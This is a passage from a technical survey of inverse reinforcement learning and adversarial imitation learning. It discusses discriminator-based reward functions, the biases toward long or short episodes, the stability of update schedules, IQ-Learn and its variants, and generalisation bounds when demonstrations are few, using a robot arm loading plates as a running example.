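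*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) argues for the reverse KL divergence for this reason, and reports that behavioural cloning and GAIL often interpolate between the expert's alternatives. Finn and colleagues argue similarly for learning a reward at all, since a flexible reward can represent both routes and a limited policy trained on it will then pick one.

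The FAIRL reward, from *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, is meant to make the policy spread out and cover the expert's behaviour from the outside. Counterintuitively, it is highest at ℓ = −1, where the policy goes about 2.7 times as often as the expert, and falls steeply where the expert goes more often. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments it did much worse than the other three rewards, probably because its exponential term can become very large. Clipping extreme values improved its performance significantly.

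### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

In many tasks an episode can end early, for example when a robot arm drops a plate or finishes the job. Standard code gives no reward after that point, which amounts to zero reward forever. A reward that is always positive therefore encourages the policy to keep the episode going, and one that is always negative encourages it to end the episode.

Suppose a robot arm is placing a plate in a rack, γ = 0.99, and the discriminator provides no information because its output D is 0.5 at every step. With the reward −log(1 − D), which is always positive, placing the plate after 100 steps gives a discounted return of 43.9, while hovering above the rack forever gives 69.3, so the arm learns to hover. With log D, which is always negative, placing the plate gives −43.9. Dropping it and ending the episode on the tenth step gives −10.2, even if D is only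 0.01 at that step, so the arm learns to drop the plate.

A trained discriminator doesn't necessarily fix this. In an example from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, while the policy goes back to state 1 once before reaching the goal. The best discriminator for these two paths gives a GAIL reward of 0.69 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 1.10 for reaching the goal and zero for going back. At γ = 0.99, the policy's path has a discounted return of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's.

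Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, considered an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for the expert's action and zero for any other. If the discount factor γ is at least 0.618, as nearly every value used in practice is, an agent gets at least as much return by looping just before the goal as by reaching it. If other actions receive an equally large negative reward, neither looping nor stopping early gives a higher return than following the expert. This supports using log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, as the reward.

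*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* points out that a discriminator can easily tell an untrained policy from the expert, so early in training the signed reward is mostly negative and the policy may learn to end episodes quickly.

These biases can also make an algorithm look better than it is. On Hopper, where falling over ends the episode, a policy trained with GAIL's reward and a discriminator fixed at 0.5 reached about a third of the expert's return, outperforming behavioural cloning without using any demonstrations. Jena and colleagues found that the opposite bias helped in simple grid worlds where only reaching the goal ends the episode. With log D as the reward and a fixed discriminator, the agent still learned to reach the goal.

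*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* corrects the bias by learning a reward for what happens after the end. It adds an absorbing state, which follows the last real state and repeats for ever, to both the expert's trajectories and the policy's. An extra input to the discriminator marks this state, and all the other inputs are set to zero. The final step is then worth

r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(absorbing state) / (1 − γ).

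If D is 0.5 everywhere, the absorbing state also earns 0.69 per step, so an episode of any length has a return of 69.3 and the arm gains nothing by hovering. In the experiments, adding this formula directly was much less stable than learning the value estimates step by step.

A simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks quickly failed completely with GAIL's reward and no correction, despite 600 human demonstrations. With the full method, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

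The absorbing state is the same however an episode ends, so placing the plate and dropping it can earn mostly the same final reward. Jena and colleagues tested this on grid worlds where an agent could also end the episode by opening the wrong door or touching lava. Agents trained with their version of the correction or with log D settled on poor policies, while those trained with the signed reward did better. They used only three random seeds per method.

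Orsini and colleagues compared the rewards on ten tasks, five of which end early after a fall or a dropped object. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives on those five, which suggests that much of the learning came from the survival bonus. With absorbing states, this advantage disappeared. The signed reward was then best on every task with demonstrations from a trained agent, and −log(1 − D) was best with human demonstrations.

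*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) found that the positive reward works well on typical continuous control tasks, while the signed reward suits only particular kinds of task. Many standard benchmarks reward staying upright, so this result may be due more to the benchmarks than to imitation learning itself.

### Searching for a better conversion

Chirra and colleagues searched for a conversion function automatically instead of deriving one from a divergence. They started with the four functions in the table and gave pairs of them, with their scores, to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, which wrote a new function as code. The researchers then trained policies with the new function. They scored each function by the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, which measures how far one set of points must move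 to match the other. Ten generations of 20 candidates took three hours on a simplified version of the game *Space Invaders*.

The best of the 200 candidates was

r = ½ σ(ℓ) [tanh(ℓ) + 1],

where σ is the sigmoid function. This simplifies to σ(ℓ) σ(2ℓ), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The resulting algorithm, Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL), reduced the distance to the expert by 20% compared with GAIL, the best of the starting functions, and raised the normalised return by 12.5%.

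DAIL also beat the four original rewards overall on two other simplified Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. However, AIRL's reward had a slightly higher median on the robot tasks and did better on Reacher. DAIL still beat GAIL in *Space Invaders* with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. A second search found similar curves, and the same function ranked among the top five in a search on *Breakout*.

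The likely reason is that DAIL's function gives almost no reward for random actions but still rewards good actions more than mediocre ones. During training, most values of ℓ lay between −1 and 0, with a tail near −2 that came from almost random actions. At ℓ = −2, GAIL's reward is still 18% of its value at ℓ = 0, while DAIL's is less than 1%. A plain sigmoid, which falls more slowly than DAIL's function, did worse in a direct comparison.

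DAIL's advantage over GAIL depended on the discriminator's regularisation. Averaged over the three games, DAIL scored higher with three of the five settings, including the gradient penalty used in the search (0.85 against 0.73). GAIL scored higher with no regularisation (0.85 against 0.80) and with an entropy bonus (0.73 against 0.61). DAIL has no convergence guarantee, because its reward doesn't correspond to any f-divergence.

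Like GAIL's reward, DAIL's is never negative, so it still favours long episodes. The tests are little evidence of how much this matters, because survival helps in the three games and all episodes in the robot tasks lasted exactly 1,000 steps. No test involved a task like loading a dish rack, where the episode ends when the job is done.

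## How far to train the policy between reward updates

The likelihood gradient compares the expert with the optimal policy for the current reward. Each reward update changes that optimal policy, so the policy being trained is always somewhat out of date. A programmer can retrain it fully before each reward update, improve it only a little, or rewrite the problem so that a single network supplies both the reward and the policy.

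### Retraining the policy every time

Maximum Entropy Deep IRL reruns soft value iteration after each reward update, which takes little compute on a grid of a thousand cells. Retraining the policy after every update would be impractical on a robot arm. If training takes a million steps at 20 steps a second, each reward update adds about 14 hours, and a thousand updates take about 19 months.

In the worst case, standard IRL needs far more interactions. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that for some problems with |A| actions and T steps, it needs on the order of |A|ᵀ interactions to get within half of the best possible return. With two actions and 100 steps, that is about 10³⁰. The difficulty is exploration. Even if the current reward is high along the expert's path and low everywhere else, a standard learner still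 has to try the other paths to find out that they are worse (*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

Planning only a short way ahead reduces computation. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu) samples short control sequences from the current state, weights them by importance, updates the cost network, executes the first control and repeats. If the KL divergence between the planned and demonstrated control sequences always stays below ε, the mismatch between the states the learner and expert visit grows only linearly with T. But a short plan can miss later consequences, such as a grip on the plate making the final tilt impossible. The method also needs a simulator that can return to the current state for every sampled sequence.

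### Updating the reward and the policy together

Updating the reward after a single policy step takes much less computation, but the gradient is then computed from a policy that is not yet optimal for the current rewards. In the earlier example with three slots, the correct rewards are 1.39, −0.69 and −0.69, and the optimal policy is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the rewards are already correct but the policy still picks the slots equally often, the gradient should be zero but is instead (0.47, −0.23, −0.23), which pushes the rewards past their correct values. Guided cost learning corrects for this lag in the policy with importance weights, but GAIL and most later methods do not.

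Overshooting can go on forever. Suppose the arm can pass a glass on the left or the right, and the expert goes left half of the time. Let w be the reward for going left, with the right worth zero, and let x be the amount by which the policy's probability of going left exceeds one half. The expert's return minus the policy's is −wx. The reward update increases this difference and the policy update decreases it, so with a step size of η,

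w ← w − ηx and x ← x + ηw.

The solution is w = x = 0. Training starts at w = 0 and x = 0.2, with η = 0.1. The policy goes left too often, so the reward for going left falls, and the policy starts to go left less. When x reaches zero, the policy matches the expert, but by then w is about −0.2, so the next update carries the policy past the solution. Each simultaneous update of w and x multiplies w² + x² by 1 + η². A full circle takes 63 updates and ends 37% further from the solution than it began. If the policy update uses the new value of w instead of the old one, the distance stops growing, but w and x still circle the solution.

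When the policy and reward circle the solution, their average is close to it, which is why many guarantees for such games apply to an average. In the standard algorithms that Swamy and colleagues describe, either each new reward is a response to a mixture of all past policies, or each new policy trains on the average of all past rewards. Their experiments instead use optimistic mirror descent, which extrapolates from recent gradients so that the latest policy converges, not just the average.

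An entropy bonus also helps because it damps the circling. With an entropy weight of 0.05, the policy update near the solution becomes roughly x ← x + η(w − 0.2x). The circles then shrink by about 0.5% per step at η = 0.1, but still grow at η = 0.3. With the maximum entropy model's weight of 1, the circling disappears at η = 0.1.

### One policy improvement, one reward step

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove that a single loop can work if the policy adapts faster than the reward. Each iteration of their algorithm, ML-IRL, has four steps:

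1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Improve the policy once, by making each action's probability proportional to exp(Q).
3. Draw one expert trajectory from the dataset and run the new policy once.
4. Move the reward weights by a small step α times the difference between the two trajectories' discounted sums of ∇r_θ.

If the reward stayed fixed, each policy improvement would shrink the error in Q by a factor of at least γ. Each reward update adds some error back. Let eₖ be the largest error in Q at iteration k, and let δ be a bound on how much one update can change any single reward. The proof then gives

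eₖ ≤ γeₖ₋₁ + 2δ/(1 − γ),

so the error settles at or below 2δ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 this is 20,000δ, and the reward may change by only 0.0001 per update if the error in Q is to stay below 2. This is a worst-case bound and the real error is probably much smaller, but it explains why long tasks need a slowly changing reward.

For a run of K iterations, the theorem sets α proportional to 1/√K. The average gap between the log-probabilities of the current policy and the optimal one then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, and so does the average squared gradient of the likelihood. Making either ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many iterations. If the reward is linear, the likelihood is concave and training converges to the global optimum, but with a neural network reward it may settle at a poor local optimum.

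The theorem's assumptions fit deep networks badly. It needs the reward's gradient with respect to the weights to be bounded and to change smoothly. Zeng and colleagues' own reward network uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, so its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off and is bounded only if the weights are. The theorem also assumes that the influence of the starting state fades at a geometric rate under every policy. This assumption fails if the arm can break the plate and nothing resets the scene. The first step of the algorithm needs the exact soft Q-function, which nobody can compute for a robot arm.

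In practice, Zeng and colleagues replaced the first two steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with an entropy bonus. They ran ten episodes of SAC between reward updates and used five policy trajectories for each reward gradient. The learning rate was 0.003 for the policy and 0.0001 for the reward. With one demonstration, ML-IRL scored 4,984 on the simulated Ant task, compared with 1,154 for GAIL and 5,926 for the expert. But f-IRL, an earlier method that its developers also ran in a single loop without a convergence proof, scored 4,572, so most of the improvement over GAIL doesn't depend on having such a proof.

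In a follow-up, *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), including several of the same researchers, acknowledge that the exact Q-function is unavailable and that the SAC version has no guarantee. They prove convergence when a single approximate Q-learning step replaces the exact calculation. The average squared gradient now shrinks only as K^(−1/8), where K is the number of iterations, so halving it takes 256 times as many iterations.

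Their theorem applies to very wide two-layer ReLU networks with only the first layer trained. Such a network is almost linear in its weights, so the likelihood is again nearly concave and the algorithm approaches the global optimum. The remaining error vanishes only as the width goes to infinity, and the proof assumes a finite number of actions, which excludes continuous torques. The guarantee covers only the likelihood, although the paper describes the result as recovering the true reward. The experiments used networks only 64 units wide and still ran ten episodes between reward steps.

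### Starting from states the expert visited

Changing the schedule doesn't remove the exploration problem, because the policy still has to find good behaviour. Swamy and colleagues observed that the demonstrations already show where good behaviour goes. Their No-Regret Moment Matching algorithm (NRMM) uses this as follows:

1. Pick a random time step and put the learner in a state that the expert visited at that step.
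2. Take a random action, then follow the current policy to the end of the episode.
3. Record the total reward from that point under the current reward function.
4. Update the policy to favour the actions with higher totals, using all the data so far.

In the plate task, some episodes begin with the arm already holding the plate just above the slot, so the learner can discover that lowering it is good without first finding its way there. The number of interactions each iteration needs now grows at most as the cube of the task length T, so doubling T multiplies the bound by 8 instead of squaring it. Despite the paper's title, the policy still learns by trial and error from a reward, but it no longer has to search the whole state space.

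With this procedure, the learner can find out which mistakes matter, which it can't do with behavioural cloning. In one example, the learner has to stay in the top two of three rows, the expert always stays in the middle row, and the learner's policy sometimes slips down a row on the second step. A cloned policy goes straight ahead on the first step because the expert did, so a slip takes it into the bottom row. A learner that runs the rest of the episode finds that if it moves up first, a slip only takes it back to the middle row.

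However, NRMM protects less well against compounding errors than standard IRL. It trains the policy from the expert's states, so the policy may never learn to recover from the states that its own mistakes lead to. The upper bound on NRMM's loss of return is ε̄T², where ε̄ is the average training error and T is the number of steps in the task, while the bound for standard IRL is linear in T. If the relevant error for each method is 0.001 and the task has 100 steps, the bounds are 10 for NRMM and 0.1 for standard IRL.

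FILTER, the practical version, therefore mixes the two kinds of start. In simulated walking and running tasks, starting from an expert state half the time worked better than always starting from one. In two mazes, where exploration is much harder, always starting from expert states worked better. FILTER learned faster than a strong GAIL-like baseline in four of five environments. Swamy and colleagues could prove little about the mixture because doing well on average over both kinds of start doesn't guarantee doing well from either one.

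All of this requires resetting the learner to any recorded state. Most simulators allow this if the recordings contain the full state and not just camera images. A person could place a real arm in a recorded pose, but could hardly set every joint moving at the right speed. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) avoids resets by adding the expert's transitions to the learner's replay buffer and using the expert's next action when estimating values. This lets the learner learn that the expert's states are valuable before it has reached them, and it sped up training considerably on standard simulated control tasks.

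### Learning one Q-function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the alternation by making one network do both jobs. Reinforcement learning usually takes r as given and solves the soft value equation, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], for Q. Since V is itself computed from Q, rearranging the equation gives the reward in terms of Q alone:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

Any Q-network therefore defines a reward for which it is already the correct soft Q-function. The optimal policy for that reward is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so the policy doesn't have to be trained. For a single observed transition, Q(s, a) − γV(s′) gives the reward, and averaging that difference over possible next states gives r(s, a).

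The IRL objective can now be written with Q alone. The best achievable return plus entropy from the starting state is V(s₀), so the quantity to maximise is

J(Q) = E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁))] − E[V(s₀)] − ψ(r),

where ψ is a penalty on the reward, usually its average square over the expert's data. This function is concave in the values of Q. With only one function to optimise, there is no second player to circle around.

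The formula also shows how close IQ-Learn is to behavioural cloning. The same cancellation of values as in the likelihood gradient turns V(s₀) into a sum of γᵗ(V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁)) over the expert's trajectories, leaving

J(Q) = E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ))] − ψ(r).

The first term is the cloning objective, because Q − V is the log-probability of the action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point and adds that raising Q equally for every action in a state leaves this term unchanged. Only the penalty connects the value of one state to that of the next and determines which of the many equally well-fitting rewards is learned. Garg and colleagues nevertheless got the best online results by estimating the V(s₀) term from an equal mix of expert and policy samples, which made training more stable.

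With continuous actions such as torques, computing V requires integrating over all possible actions. IQ-Learn then trains a separate policy to approximate exp(Q − V), so it again alternates between updating the policy and updating Q.

### Why the reward depends on the dynamics

Suppose a push moves the plate over the slot, where V is 10, and the network gives this push a Q of 9.4. At γ = 0.99, its reward, Q − γV, is 9.4 − 9.9 = −0.5. With a heavier plate, the same push stops short, in a state where V is 4. The reward is now 9.4 − 3.96 = 5.44, so the failed push scores much higher than the successful one. This happens because Q still includes the value of the state that the push used to reach. Garg and colleagues list this dependence on the dynamics as a limitation, and Zeng and colleagues could not use the reward to retrain a simulated ant after disabling two of its legs.

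The reward is also a small difference between large numbers. If every step earns 1 and γ is 0.99, then without entropy Q and V are both 100, and the formula gives 100 − 99 = 1. A 1% error in Q alone would double the reward or reduce it to zero. The policy is less sensitive because it depends only on differences in Q between actions in the same state.

IQ-Learn imitated experts very well in its first tests. With one demonstration, it scored 5,227 on Humanoid, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. Zeng and colleagues found IQ-Learn's training unstable and used the published scores for tasks where they couldn't reproduce its results. Their own GAIL runs scored 3,016 on Humanoid with one demonstration and a similar expert, so the size of IQ-Learn's advantage depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned GAIL.

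Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of changing dynamics in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, which applies IQ-Learn to computer chip layout. They treated each of 50 expert-assisted layouts of one design as a sequence of blocks placed one at a time, and trained a Q-network on the sequences. Placing a block has the same predictable effect on every chip, so the reward Q(s, a) − γV(s′) needs no averaging over next states and stays meaningful on a new design. They then trained a fresh policy on this reward. On one benchmark, the policy reduced wire length by 5.4% and routing congestion by more than 70% on average, but its timing results were mixed.

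### Corrections to IQ-Learn

The theory behind IQ-Learn penalises large rewards only on the expert's data, but its code for continuous control also penalises them on the policy's data. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what this change does. With a penalty of c times the average squared reward, the best rewards in the two cases are

expert data only: r = (1 − ρ_π/ρ_E) / (2c)

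equal mix of both: r = (ρ_E − ρ_π) / (c(ρ_E + ρ_π)).

If c = 0.5 and the policy spends 100 steps somewhere that the expert spends one, the first formula gives −99 and the second gives −1.96. The first has no lower limit, which can make the targets for Q explode, while the second always lies between −2 and 2 for this value of c. The second formula equals (2D − 1)/c, where D is the ideal discriminator.

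The mixed penalty also depends on the policy, so exp(Q − V) is no longer exactly the right policy. LS-IQ corrects this with an additional network. It also clips the targets for Q to the range that the bounded reward allows and learns a value for the absorbing state, which IQ-Learn had treated incorrectly. These changes helped most in tasks that can end early. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ instead of IQ-Learn to train a fast vision-based drone, partly for its stability and treatment of absorbing states.

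In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) return to alternating updates. Their objective is IQ-Learn's without the entropy bonus and the penalty, but they solve it with a separate policy and Q-function. The algorithm never interacts with the environment. In each round, it finds the Q-function under which the expert's recorded actions score highest relative to the policy's, then multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(ηQ) and normalises them.

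If every policy's Q-function is linear in known features, the learned policy comes within ε of the expert's return using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². This result holds even if the network can't represent the expert's policy, which is useful when the expert is a person, but it assumes a finite set of actions. IQ-Learn is simpler to run because it removes the alternation, but so far the alternating version has the stronger guarantee.

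### A discriminator made of two policies

It is also possible to drop the policy step by building the policy into the discriminator. In 2020, Barde, Roy and colleagues, in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, replaced the reward model in Finn and colleagues' trajectory discriminator with a trainable policy π̃:

D(τ) = Πₜ π̃(aₜ | sₜ) / [Πₜ π̃(aₜ | sₜ) + Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ)].

Here π is the policy that produced the latest samples. The transition probabilities cancel, as they do in relative entropy IRL. The algorithm trains π̃ to distinguish expert trajectories from those sampled from π, copies π̃ into π, collects new samples and repeats. The discriminator is optimal when π̃ equals the expert's policy, so training the discriminator also optimizes the policy.

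Products over whole trajectories are as hard to work with here as in guided cost learning, so Barde and colleagues also split trajectories into shorter windows. Using one-step windows works well in practice but assumes that the expert and the policy visit each state equally often, which is true only once imitation has succeeded. The method was competitive with standard adversarial imitation on a range of control tasks. It produces no separate reward network, and under the maximum entropy model the log-probabilities of π̃ equal Q − V, which depends on the dynamics as IQ-Learn's Q does.

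## Few demonstrations against many policy samples in continuous spaces

Sample-based IRL compares a fixed set of expert demonstrations with fresh samples from the policy, whatever the update schedule. A robot arm's angles, speeds and torques vary continuously, so the policy will almost never reproduce a recorded combination exactly. A flexible enough reward network can therefore separate the two sets perfectly, even if the policy behaves exactly like the expert.

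### Perfect separation

A discriminator that outputs 1 at the 2,000 recorded state-action pairs and 0 everywhere else classifies every recording and every policy sample correctly, so its loss is zero and further training can't improve it. But it is useless as a reward, because GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is then zero for everything the policy does, whether the arm slots the plate neatly or throws it.

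The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same defect. Let P put probability 1/m on each of m recorded points, let Q be the distribution of policy samples, which has a continuous density, and let M be the average of P and Q. Q gives the recorded points zero probability, so M is exactly half of P there. Everywhere else, M is half of Q. Both log-ratios are therefore log 2, and

KL(P ‖ M) + KL(Q ‖ M) = log 2 + log 2 = 2 log 2.

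This divergence is the largest that any two distributions can have. It doesn't depend on m or Q, so neither more demonstrations nor a better policy reduces it.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a Gaussian distribution is at this maximum distance even from a finite sample of itself. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far points have to move, also fails in high dimensions. If the Gaussian is scaled so that a typical point lies at distance 1 from the centre, the Wasserstein distance between it and its own sample is at least 1.1, unless the sample is exponentially large in the number of dimensions. Two random points from this Gaussian are only about 1.4 apart, so by this measure the sample looks almost unrelated to its source.

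Maximum likelihood can go wrong in a similar way, even with Z computed exactly. Suppose a task consists of one action between 0 and 1, with ten demonstrations. Let the reward be h in a window of width exp(−h)/10 around each demonstration and zero elsewhere. Z stays below 2, so the average log-likelihood exceeds h − log 2 and grows without limit as h increases. At h = 10, 10,000 uniformly random actions have a 64% chance of missing all ten windows. This problem is separate from the unbounded loss in guided cost learning, which comes from small batches.

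Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching would also require the policy to avoid every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations, which is impossible for a policy with noisy actions.

With unlimited demonstrations, exact matching is a sensible goal. Bergerault and colleagues prove that two policies with the same occupancy measure choose actions identically in every state they visit. But if the expert is deterministic, its samples can still be perfectly separable from the policy's. Suppose the expert always applies the same torques in a given state, while the policy adds a little Gaussian noise. The expert's state-action pairs then form a thin surface in the space of all pairs, and the policy lands exactly on that surface with probability zero, so the divergence is at its maximum however small the noise.

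Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, study thin surfaces of this kind in image GANs. They prove that if real and generated images lie on two such surfaces that don't line up, a perfect discriminator exists and is flat almost everywhere on both. To test this, they trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy approached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generated images looked very good.

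Finite samples can produce a flat discriminator even when the data doesn't lie on thin surfaces. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) derives this flatness as an inevitable consequence of replacing the true averages in the GAN objective with sample averages. The link between GANs and the Jensen–Shannon divergence holds for an idealised objective, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that it doesn't guarantee that practical training is stable or the discriminator's gradients are useful everywhere.

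### Ten demonstrations on a line

Real discriminators have limited flexibility and are not trained to perfection. To see how much flexibility is too much, suppose the only thing to imitate is where the arm releases the plate along the edge of the rack, measured from 0 to 1. The expert and the policy both already release it uniformly along the edge, so the correct discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. The training data consist of 10 demonstrations and 10,000 policy samples.

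If the edge is divided into five equal bins and the discriminator chooses one output per bin, each bin contains 2 ± 1.3 demonstrations and 2,000 ± 40 policy samples (mean ± standard deviation). The standard deviation is 63% of the mean for demonstrations but only 2% for policy samples, so nearly all the error comes from the demonstrations.

If the five bins happen to contain 4, 1, 2, 3 and 0 demonstrations, the best discriminator outputs about 0.67, 0.33, 0.5, 0.6 and 0 when the two datasets have equal weight. A policy trained on these outputs would learn to favour the first bin and avoid the last, although the expert has no such preference. There is a 48% chance that at least one bin is empty.

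With 1,000 bins, each bin contains about ten policy samples, but at least 990 contain no demonstration. The discriminator therefore outputs zero on at least 99% of the edge and about 0.99 in a bin with one demonstration. A new demonstration from the same expert would have about a 99% chance of landing where the discriminator outputs zero.

The table shows how different the expert and the policy appear on average, assuming enough policy samples to know the policy's distribution exactly. Each figure is the share of probability that would have to move between bins to make the two histograms equal, and the correct value is always zero.

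| Bins | Apparent mismatch with 10 demonstrations | Apparent mismatch with 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 24% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 37% |

Using fewer bins reduces the false mismatch but also hides real mismatches. With a single bin, the discriminator outputs 0.5 even if the policy releases every plate at the same point. With two bins, it can't detect a policy that releases plates only along the outer quarter of the edge at each end.

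A real arm makes the choice much harder because it has more dimensions. Seven joint angles, seven speeds and seven torques make 21 numbers, not counting the plate. Dividing each into just two ranges gives about 2.1 million cells, and 2,000 recorded steps can occupy at most 0.1% of them. A neural network can apply what it learns from one recorded step to similar ones, because it doesn't use separate cells. How well this works depends on which steps the network treats as similar.

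### More policy samples

Extra policy samples can't make up for missing demonstrations. In the five-bin example, the variance of the difference between the two measured shares of a bin is

0.16/m + 0.16/n = 0.016 + 0.000016.

Raising n from 10,000 to a million reduces the total by 0.1%. Ten more demonstrations cut it in half.

More policy samples can make a very flexible discriminator worse. Suppose the discriminator has fitted every training example and gives each new point the label of its nearest neighbour. With ten demonstrations and ten policy samples, it labels half of the edge as expert on average. With the same ten demonstrations and 10,000 policy samples, it labels only 0.1% as expert, because policy samples closely surround every demonstration. Real networks are usually smoother than this, and extra samples still help to find behaviour that the reward overrates, such as slamming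 the plate into the rack.

Pooling the two datasets without reweighting them also shifts the discriminator's log-odds by log(m/n), which is log(0.001) = −6.9 in the example. The policy there is perfect, so the discriminator should output 0.5, but it outputs 0.001.

If the reward is the log-odds, as in AIRL, the shift acts as a constant penalty of 6.9 per step, so the arm can increase its return by dropping the plate early, as it can with log D. The shift affects GAIL's reward differently because that reward can't go below zero. With balanced data, it equals log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π), so a pair that the expert visits three times as often as the policy has a reward of 1.39, twice that of a pair they visit equally often. After the shift, the rewards are about 0.003 and 0.001, a ratio of three to one, and both are so small that an entropy bonus could easily outweigh them.

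A programmer can easily remove the shift by drawing equally many expert and policy examples for each batch, multiplying the loss on each demonstration by n/m, or adding log(n/m) to the log-odds after training. For an ideal discriminator, all three methods give the same log-odds.

With equal batches, however, training goes through the ten demonstrations 1,000 times for every pass through the 10,000 policy samples. The next round uses new policy samples but the same ten demonstrations. The network therefore has far more opportunity to memorise the expert's data than the policy's.

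### Why a restricted network can generalise

If perfect separation were the whole story, GAIL could not have learned to run from four demonstrations. One explanation is that a network of limited size can't represent a separate spike at every recorded point. Arora and colleagues define a distance that takes this limit into account. For a class F of discriminators, the neural-net distance between two distributions is

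d_F(P, Q) = max over D in F of | E_P[D] − E_Q[D] |.

The mismatch in the table above is exactly this distance when F contains the functions with one output between 0 and 1 per bin.

Arora and colleagues prove that for a network with p weights, the distance measured from samples is within ε of the true distance if each side has at least about

p log(p/ε) / ε²

samples, up to constants. The proof works because a network with p weights can represent only a limited number of noticeably different functions, so sample averages are accurate for all of them at once. The same demonstrations can also serve for many rounds of training. The guarantee holds throughout K rounds as long as log K is no larger than p.

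The theorem assumes independent samples, bounded weights, and outputs that change smoothly with the weights. It also covers other bounded GAN losses, including a slightly modified version of the ordinary logarithmic loss, which is itself unbounded.

For a network with p = 100,000 weights and ε = 0.1, p/ε² alone is ten million, compared with 2,000 recorded steps from the arm. The guarantee is also limited, because a discriminator with p weights can't reliably distinguish a distribution from a fixed set of roughly p/ε² samples from it. A generator that only repeats a large enough set of training images can therefore pass as the real distribution, even if the discriminator gets more data.

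Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended this kind of result to demonstrations, whose steps are not independent. For m demonstrations of T steps and a ReLU reward network with D layers of width d, their bound on the error is roughly

√(d²D / (mT/ζ)),

leaving out constants and a logarithm. The factor ζ reduces the number of steps to allow for correlation between them. The policy's samples don't appear in the bound, because the analysis takes the policy's average reward as known exactly.

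The theorem assumes bounded rewards, limits on the size of each layer's weights, and training that comes close to the best policy. It also assumes the expert's behaviour has settled into a steady pattern in which steps far apart in time are almost independent. This last assumption is reasonable for a running robot but not for an arm that picks up a plate, puts it in a rack and stops.

With three layers of width 100 and 2,000 steps, the expression above is 3.9, even with no correlation between steps. The assumptions on the weights already keep any difference in average reward below 2.9, so the bound adds no information. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about three million independent steps.

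Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, bound the return that the policy loses relative to the expert. They measure a discriminator class by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well its functions can fit random labels of +1 and −1. If a network with outputs between −1 and 1 can fit any such labelling perfectly, its complexity is 1, the maximum. The loss of return is at most

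‖r‖_F / (1 − γ) × (approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error),

and with probability 1 − δ the estimation error is at most

2C_E + 2C_π + 12Δ √(log(2/δ) / m).

C_E and C_π are the complexities measured on the expert's and the policy's samples, and Δ is the largest output a discriminator can produce. In this bound, m is the number of state-action pairs. The factor ‖r‖_F measures how large a combination of discriminators is needed to reproduce the true reward. As the discriminator class becomes richer, this factor falls and the complexities rise.

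The analysis assumes finitely many states and actions, m independent samples each from the expert and the policy, and a true reward that some combination of discriminators can represent. The last assumption rules out trivial discriminator classes, such as those containing only constant functions, which have almost no estimation error but can't distinguish any policy from the expert.

For Δ = 1, m = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is 0.52. At γ = 0.99 and ‖r‖_F = 1, this term allows a loss of 52 out of a possible 200. If correlation makes the 2,000 steps equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the allowed loss rises to about 230, which is more than any policy could lose.

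Xu and colleagues also tested the trade-off on three simulated movement tasks by penalising steep slopes in GAIL's discriminator. Penalty weights of 0.1 and 1 worked better than no penalty or a weight of 10. Removing layers, which the theory also favours, made little difference. All three analyses support limiting the discriminator's flexibility, but their bounds are far too loose to determine what size of network to use with twenty demonstrations.

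### One demonstration and a thousand steps

These bounds also can't explain why adversarial imitation often works with a single demonstration. Xu, Li and colleagues later argued in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) that the usual analysis is too pessimistic because it treats the errors at different time steps separately. They study TV-AIL, which minimises the total absolute difference between the expert's and the policy's state-action frequencies at every step.

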